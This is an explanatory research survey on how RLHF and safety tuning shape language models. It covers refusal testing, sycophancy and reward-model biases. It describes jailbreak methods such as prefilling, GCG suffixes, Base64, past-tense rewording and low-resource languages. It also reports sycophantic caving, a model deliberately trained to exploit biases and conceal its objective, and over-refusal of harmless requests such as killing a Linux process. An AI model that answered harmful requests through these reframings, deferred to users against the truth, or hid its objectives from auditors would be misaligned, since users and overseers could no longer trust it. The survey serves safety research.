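# Regularities that RLHF and safety tuning leave in language models, and what adversarial probing shows about them

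## How models are tuned to refuse, and how the tuning is tested

Safety tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. It comes after the model has learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. It also leaves unintended regularities, known as artefacts: stock opening phrases, a refusal signal along a few directions in the model's internal numbers, safety behaviour that depends on a small share of the weights, and sensitivity to the wording of a request. Researchers find artefacts largely by adversarial probing, in which they try to make the safety behaviour fail and study how it fails.

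### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probability of each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Every later probability therefore depends on the tokens already written, including the first few.

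A base model has learned only to predict text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to text about governors, federal funding and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. An aligned model is a base model that has been tuned in this way to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.

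The classic recipe has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, in supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, though developers usually count only the errors on response tokens, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Second, contractors ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Third, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

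To make a reward model, developers typically give a language model a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They fit it to the comparisons with a standard formula for preferences, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for $y_1$ gives about 88%. If labellers regularly prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals end up with higher scores on prompts that invite harmful answers. Each score applies to the whole response, not to individual tokens.

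Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and a model trained to maximize the reward alone can end up writing nonsense.

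$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose that only two tokens could open the response to some harmful request, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the aligned model 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives 1.363. At a later position, where the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the aligned model 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is about 0.005. Comparing the models token by token shows which part of a response tuning changed most.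 In training, the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, but researchers who want to measure the overall effect of tuning use the base model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of two simpler methods that came later, does not need a separate reward model. Lambert derives it by solving the objective above for the reward, which gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Training widens the gap in this quantity between the chosen response and the rejected one. Because the objective depends only on the gap, both responses can become less likely as long as the rejected one does so faster, and some of the freed probability may go to text that no labeller judged.

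Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add the comparison between responses to supervised fine-tuning. Their loss is the usual one on the chosen response plus a small term that rewards higher odds for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and it needs no reference model. They distrusted imitation alone because, when they trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses became more likely as well. The model had learned the register of the conversations but not which answers to avoid. RLHF, DPO and ORPO are all forms of preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better.

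Leading developers now use longer training recipes, with heavy reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some also merge several specialist models into one as a final stage. According to Lambert, nine were merged for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Research on refusal lags behind these methods. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, was still a test subject in November 2026, and findings about it may not apply to a frontier model.

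### Activations, linear probes and the chat template

Inside the model, each token position has a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer uses the list to compute a correction, then adds the correction to the list. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are called activations. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the activations at the last position into logits. Researchers treat the list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a "direction" in the model's activations is a direction in that space.

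A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher records the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups, and tests the probe on new prompts. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain a harm representation, a signal that indicates whether the model registers a request as harmful. But the probe may have learned to detect a topic or word that often accompanies harm, and the model may not use the signal when it generates its output. Testing either possibility requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

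The chat template is the fixed set of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Its last tokens open the assistant's turn, and the model generates its response from there. Templates differ between model families. Developers put nearly all their tuning data in this format, so an aligned model has learned how to respond, including when to refuse, in that format.

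### Four kinds of probe

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning changes a model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of the response. Much of the testing bears on this hypothesis, which they call shallow safety alignment. It is narrower than the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that tuning in general mostly changes style and format and leaves the knowledge from pretraining unchanged. Lambert rejects the broader hypothesis, citing what reinforcement learning now adds to reasoning, but one could agree with him and still accept the narrower claim about refusals.

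The most familiar probes change the input. The tester rewords the request, translates it, sets it inside a story or appends a string found by a search program. Anyone who can send a prompt can try the handmade changes, but search methods such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which looks for a string that makes an agreeable opening more likely, need the model's weights. A successful attack shows that refusal does not cover that form of the request, but not whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and answered anyway. A failed attack shows even less. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran GCG against two Llama models and succeeded on roughly one prompt in twenty, but they gave it less computing power than its inventors did, so the result reflects that limit as much as the models themselves.

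In prefilling, or forcing an opening, a tester fixes the first tokens of the model's response and lets the model continue. This requires being able to write the start of the assistant's turn. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial interfaces have also allowed it, including Anthropic's for Claude in 2024. If the model continues with harmful text, the safeguard depended on how the response began. The test does not show that the model would ever begin that way unaided. It also does not prove that tuning left the later tokens unchanged, because any text predictor tends to continue a text in the way it started. Testers can run the base model with the same opening for comparison.

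An experimenter who has the weights can also edit the model, either by removing or adding a direction in the activations while it runs or by changing the weights themselves. These edits give causal evidence. If removing a direction stops the refusals but leaves ordinary answers intact, refusal in that model depended on that direction. Ordinary answers have to be checked because a broken model also stops refusing. But other parts of the network may carry refusal as well, and a reworded prompt may get past the safeguard by a different route. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, ties every such finding to the model versions and the type of edit tested.

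The last kind of probe is further training, which requires access to the model's weights or a commercial fine-tuning service. If a short run on a few examples brings harmful answers back, the knowledge behind them must have survived safety tuning, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. The amount of training needed to bring them back is a rough measure of how firmly the safeguard held. But training can change every weight at once, so the loss of refusals does not by itself show which weights or tokens the safeguard depends on.

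### Attack success, its judges, and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that yield harmful output under a given probe. The prompts usually come from fixed lists, such as AdvBench (520 prompts) or HEx-PHI (330). A rate means little unless it is reported with the model, probe, number of attempts and judge used to produce it. Ulurmak and Kurban found that no single protocol is used consistently across frontier models.

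The simplest way to judge whether an attack worked is to search the response for phrases that signal refusal. A response that contains none of them counts as a successful attack. A common list has 37 entries, including "I cannot" and "I apologize" but also "never" and "is not", so even a thoroughly harmful answer can be counted as a refusal because it contains an ordinary word. The method can also count a harmless response as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues describe a model that agreed to a bomb-making request and then gave a recipe for sauce.

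Their study applied eight automatic judges to the same outputs, 520 for each pairing of model and probe. The table shows the percentage of responses that five of those judges and one human annotator labeled as successful attacks.

| Judge | GCG, Llama-2-7B | GCG, Llama-3-8B | Edited activations, Llama-2-7B | Edited activations, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | no labels | no labels |
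| Phrase list | 6.7 | 6.3 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no with written criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 86.5 | 91.3 |

Under GCG, Llama-2 is more vulnerable than Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation, and the annotator found almost no difference. Much of the Moderation figure is error. Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator did not consider unsafe, and the phrase list classified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The edited-activation columns show the opposite error in the phrase list, which counts some unsafe responses as refusals. Its figure for Llama-2 is almost 15 points below Llama Guard 3's, so at least one response in seven contained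 a listed phrase even though Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe.

Model judges usually agree with humans, because most responses are easy to judge, but they can be much less reliable on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with 6,642 human labels and finds them, on average, little better than chance. Its sample was hard because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the flag in 1,437 cases (22%). On mixed samples, judge and humans agreed far more often, on 94.8% of 97 items in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) and on 90.8% of 500 responses from audio-language models in *SARSteer* (2025). In the GCG outputs of Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the annotator counted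 as successes. When few attacks succeed, a judge can therefore have high overall agreement and still misjudge many of the successes.

Judging errors tend to overstate the number of successful attacks. All five errors in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* did so, as did 43 of the 46 in *SARSteer*, though the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes the annotator found. The size of the bias depends on the judge. On the same 190 conversation turns in *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as compliant and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. Repeated attempts inflate the count further. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, and its errors are independent, an attack that tries a hundred times and needs one flag will be counted as successful 63% of the time against a model that never complies. This raises the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that samples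 up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

A gap of two or three points between models may therefore be due to the choice of judge. Large gaps are more reliable. With every judge that Wan and colleagues tried, editing activations scored at least 58 points higher than GCG.

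A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They count how often a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lambert recalls a well-known case from 2023, when Llama 2's chat model would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process and lectured the user on harming living beings. Claude 2.1 refused a similar question about Python. Lambert does not attribute such cases to training alone, because the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation, also affects how readily a model refuses.

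## Habits learned from the reward signal (2022 onward)

The people whose comparisons train a reward model respond to more than accuracy, and may favour an answer because it is long, sounds familiar or agrees with them. Any feature that correlates with approval in the data can raise the reward model's score, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards that feature. The effects researchers have studied most closely are longer answers, agreement with the user and less varied output.

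### How a correlation becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the RLHF objective given in the previous section. If training could reach any distribution over responses, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has some feature, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it does not. The frequency of the feature then changes by

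$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The feature becomes more common if it goes along with high reward among the responses that the reference model already writes.

Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers to a prompt endorse the user's mistake. Those answers score 0.5 and all others score 0, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that labellers prefer the endorsement 62% of the time. Training raises the share of endorsements from 20% to 65% with $\beta$ = 0.25, and to 97% with $\beta$ = 0.1. At the lower $\beta$, a mild preference among labellers becomes something the model does almost every time. If the reference model never endorsed the mistake, the share would stay at zero.

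The same reasoning applies to best-of-N selection (not the attack of the same name), which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Average rewards do not always predict the result. Strong optimisation gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional responses can reverse the direction that the averages suggest.

### Longer answers

Early RLHF researchers noticed that outputs grew longer but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues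 with machine-generated preferences.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
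| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin before and after training. On the WebGPT dataset, almost all of the reward gain came from producing longer answers. On the Stack dataset, more of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared, perhaps because answers were already close to the length limit before training.

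The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. This did about as well as the learned reward, according to simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour long answers. These annotators rewarded more than length, though. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight ordinary samples gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, led it to lengthen its answers with detail rather than padding and repetition.

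They traced most of the bias to the reward models. Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the data, but the reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions followed length even when that was wrong. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT but left the reward model little better than chance, and it hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. It worked on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the annotators preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

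Newer models can grow wordy for a different reason. Reasoning models often train on tasks that a program checks, with no reward model to favour length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO, a popular algorithm for such training, divides the training signal for each response by its length. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, and wrong answers grow longer. So a long answer from a 2026 model is not, on its own, evidence that labellers liked long answers.

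### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

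To see whether human judgements encourage this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features. A regression on those features predicted which response people had preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

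The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar mixture of tendencies. Across 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. One form of sycophancy, biased feedback, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced two other forms.

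Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common as N grew, and on the others less common. The overall effect of optimisation on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

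Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. To find which training stages produce sycophancy, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model lineages in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found two behaviours with different origins. One is deference to a claim in the prompt. Every base model moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and it moved further when that person was a professor than when they were a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources.

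The other behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested models with objections that offered no reason or alternative. The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely and, depending on the model, between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. Separating the two behaviours resolves much of an old disagreement about whether tuning makes models defer to users. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF made little difference, but they had measured deference to opinions in the prompt. Later studies that blamed tuning had often measured what happens after an objection.

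Preference tuning can make a model more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, even when nothing in the data looks sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the open model OLMo-3-7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Only 4% of the DPO examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of those.

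The effect came from the models that had written the examples. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy among the trained models. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses, without contrasting them with the rejected ones, produced less than half the increase that DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

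These results weaken the popular explanation that models are sycophantic because people enjoy agreement. Human labellers can cause the problem, as the 2023 data suggest, but here a large model and a small one were enough to produce it. Preference tuning also doesn't always increase sycophancy. Both Yao and colleagues and Blank and colleagues found that DPO slightly reduced it in Tülu 3, another open recipe. The supervised fine-tuned version was the most easily swayed of the three.

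### Familiar words and reduced variety

Researchers can test for a habit such as favoring length or agreement only if they already suspect it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

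Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in one of them. Christian and colleagues think such words appeared too often in the unsafe or rejected training examples. Some evasive answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored highly both as the best thing ever and as the worst.

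Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten reward models when the question asked for the "best" thing and in eight when it asked for the "greatest". Positive words are common in English, which explains part of this. After a correction for positive and negative meaning, the effect remained in two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherited the effect from their base models. One-word answers are unusual inputs for a reward model, so these scores suggest habits to look for but do not show that training will produce them.

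RLHF makes a model's output less varied, as we would expect if the reward favours the familiar. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models coped better with prompts unlike those in training, but when sampled many times on the same prompt, they gave responses that were much more alike.

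Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss to typicality bias, a tendency of labellers to prefer text that is easy to predict. They write the learned reward as the true quality of a response plus a bonus for its probability under the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Putting this into the solution above gives

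$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%, training without the bonus would leave those probabilities unchanged. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the probabilities become 92% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues found a positive $\alpha$ in human ratings even when they compared only answers of equal correctness. Better labellers would not necessarily remove the bias, since even a slight preference for familiar text has a large effect when $\beta$ is small.

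The model can still produce the less likely answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses at once, each with a stated probability, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with ordinary prompting.

The October 2026 measurements by Yao and colleagues show a related narrowing on multiple-choice questions. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by about two to twenty. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, released models typically gave their top answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Post-training had raised accuracy by only a few points, too little to justify the added confidence. The narrowing also makes sycophancy harder to measure, because a more confident model changes its answer less often when a prompt contains a wrong claim, even if the claim moves its probabilities just as much.

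### Retraining the reward model

Developers try to correct a reward model's errors by retraining it in rounds. In each round, the current language model writes new responses, labellers compare them, and the reward model trains on the results. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can entrench errors instead. The language model moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Those responses then make up much of the next round's data, so the language model influences the reward model that will later score it. Standard training does not account for this influence because it treats each reward model as fixed.

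Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term by treating the loop as a game in which the language model moves first and the reward model adjusts. In a simplified form, the corrected reward is

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here $U$ is the true value of the response, $\phi$ is the reward model's weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The squared gradient measures how easily training on a response would change its score. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones, and it is strongest for responses whose scores would soon change anyway. Since nobody knows $U$ in practice, a second version estimates the score's error from how the score changed at the last retraining.

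In a simulation with a known $U$, standard training first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version reached the best behaviour. Drift was most likely to occur when the reward model was too small to represent $U$, and a larger reward model often did much to prevent it. New data help little if the reward model cannot fit them.

The team also tried both corrections on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with another small model standing in for the human labellers. An automatic judge compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version with access to the stand-in's true preferences beat standard training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These comparisons show that the corrections can help a language model, but they do not measure how often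 the drift occurs in commercial training.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Ordinary reward-model errors are hard to study because nobody has a full list of them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, made up a list and tested whether investigators could find it. They trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictitious reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited others left out of that training. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing.

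Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams used odd behaviour in the model's answers, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. Features that responded to text about reward-model biases pointed investigators towards the synthetic documents, which described the biases explicitly.

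The result shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but the conditions were favourable. A bias learned from ordinary comparisons leaves no document describing it. Only four teams took part, and weights and data were always supplied together, so the contest cannot show which kind of access mattered more. In follow-up tests, Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and there it disclosed biases that it concealed when writing as the assistant, which shows that the training in concealment had not fully carried over to the user role.

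Later work tested other ways of finding the same kind of objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose logits rose during fine-tuning. On a model with the same 52 beliefs and training in concealment, it found tokens including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the biases. Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", the theme that connects the biases. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the contest to a range of hidden behaviours and varies how thoroughly training conceals them, so that researchers can compare auditing tools across cases.

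### Habits beyond the opening tokens

Some of these habits are hard to explain by a change confined to the first few tokens of a response. The implanted biases are the clearest case, since "chocolate" may appear anywhere in a recipe and no standard opening leads to it. Length also depends on the whole response, because the model either stops or continues at every position. An opening such as "Here are ten reasons" can lead to a long answer, but Singhal and colleagues found that average length more than doubled on ordinary questions, which openings alone seem unlikely to explain. Biased feedback also runs through a whole review.

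It is less clear where in the response the other habits begin. Yao and colleagues read the answer to a multiple-choice question from a single token, so a model can abandon a correct answer at the very start of its response. Reduced variety could begin there too, since responses that open alike tend to continue alike. To settle whether it does, researchers would have to give the base model and the tuned model the same opening and compare how varied their continuations are.

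Preference tuning can therefore change what a model writes late in a response. If safety tuning still changes mainly the opening, the reason must be specific to refusals. One possible reason is that the preference data for refusals carry most of their signal in the early tokens.

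## Refusal that follows the wording of a request (2023 onward)

Safety tuning has to teach a model which prompts to refuse and how to word a refusal, but its examples cover only a small sample of the ways people phrase requests. Aligned models often refuse a harmful request in one wording and answer it in another. They also refuse harmless requests that contain words common in harmful ones.

### Two explanations from 2023

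Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two explanations of why attacks on safety-tuned models succeed. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. Suppose developers train a model to add a warning to every answer about investments, and a user asks for a one-word answer on whether bonds are usually less risky than shares. The model cannot both obey the user and give the warning. If its tendency to follow instructions is stronger, it omits the warning. A model can omit a refusal in the same way when an instruction about format or style leaves no room for one.

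The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does, so a model can often understand inputs that safety tuning didn't cover. If the investment examples were all in English, the model might correctly answer the same question asked in Welsh or Morse code but leave out the warning.

To test the first explanation, the team tried 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for weaknesses. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to about seven of them when the prompt told it to begin with an agreeable sentence, but to only two when it had to begin with a plain greeting. It gave eight such answers under rules that banned the usual vocabulary of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. So the content of the added instruction mattered, not just its presence.

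Evidence for the second came from Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered about eleven of the 32 requests in this form. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, and most of its other responses were unclear because it could not read the code. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, since each new ability lets a model understand more inputs that safety tuning may have missed. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

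Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused nearly all the role-play prompts that worked on GPT-4, as well as a harmless request in the same format. But at least one of the other methods succeeded for each of the 32 requests. The developers kept their training data secret, so the team could not directly check which inputs safety tuning had covered. Later researchers tested the second explanation more directly by changing the form of a request while keeping its meaning as constant as they could.

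### Tense

In 2024, putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get a model to answer it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do such things. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them worked. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, or to 65% with a stricter judge. Repeated attempts explain part of the rise, but a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0% to 53%.

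Questions about the future worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an unfamiliar tense does not fully explain the effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the tuning data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. The second explanation is reasonable, since a question about the past is a slightly different question and a general historical answer may do no harm. It also fits what they saw in OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. According to summaries of its reasoning, the model sometimes recognized that a request might be harmful but answered anyway because the request was about the past.

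The pair easily closed the gap for the past tense by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and past-tense requests answered with refusals. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack success rate on other requests fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose only to 6%.

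Refusal still depended on tense in models released in late 2025. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in several tenses, in English and in Hausa. An automatic judge rated 40% of the responses safe when the request was in the present tense, 16% in the past and 57% in the future, with the same order in all three models. The absolute rates are not very informative, because the judge was strict and the requests included things like cheating in exams. The judge may also have rated some harmless historical answers as unsafe. Still, the difference between past and future is large and in the same direction as in 2024.

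Developers seem to be closing such gaps one at a time. Hajizadeh (2026), in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, found that GPT-5-family models refused a reframing that GPT-4o-family models had often accepted, but that this resistance did not carry over to a different framing of the same requests.

### Language

Early studies found that translating a request into a language with little training data often got past the safeguards, but the effect now varies by model. In tests by Said and Sani, GPT-5.1 gave safe responses to 45% of the English prompts and 31% of the Hausa ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa (45%) than in English (37%), and Gemini 3 Pro differed little. GPT-5.1 was much safer in English than in Hausa when requests were in the present tense, but about equally unsafe in both languages when they were in the past tense.

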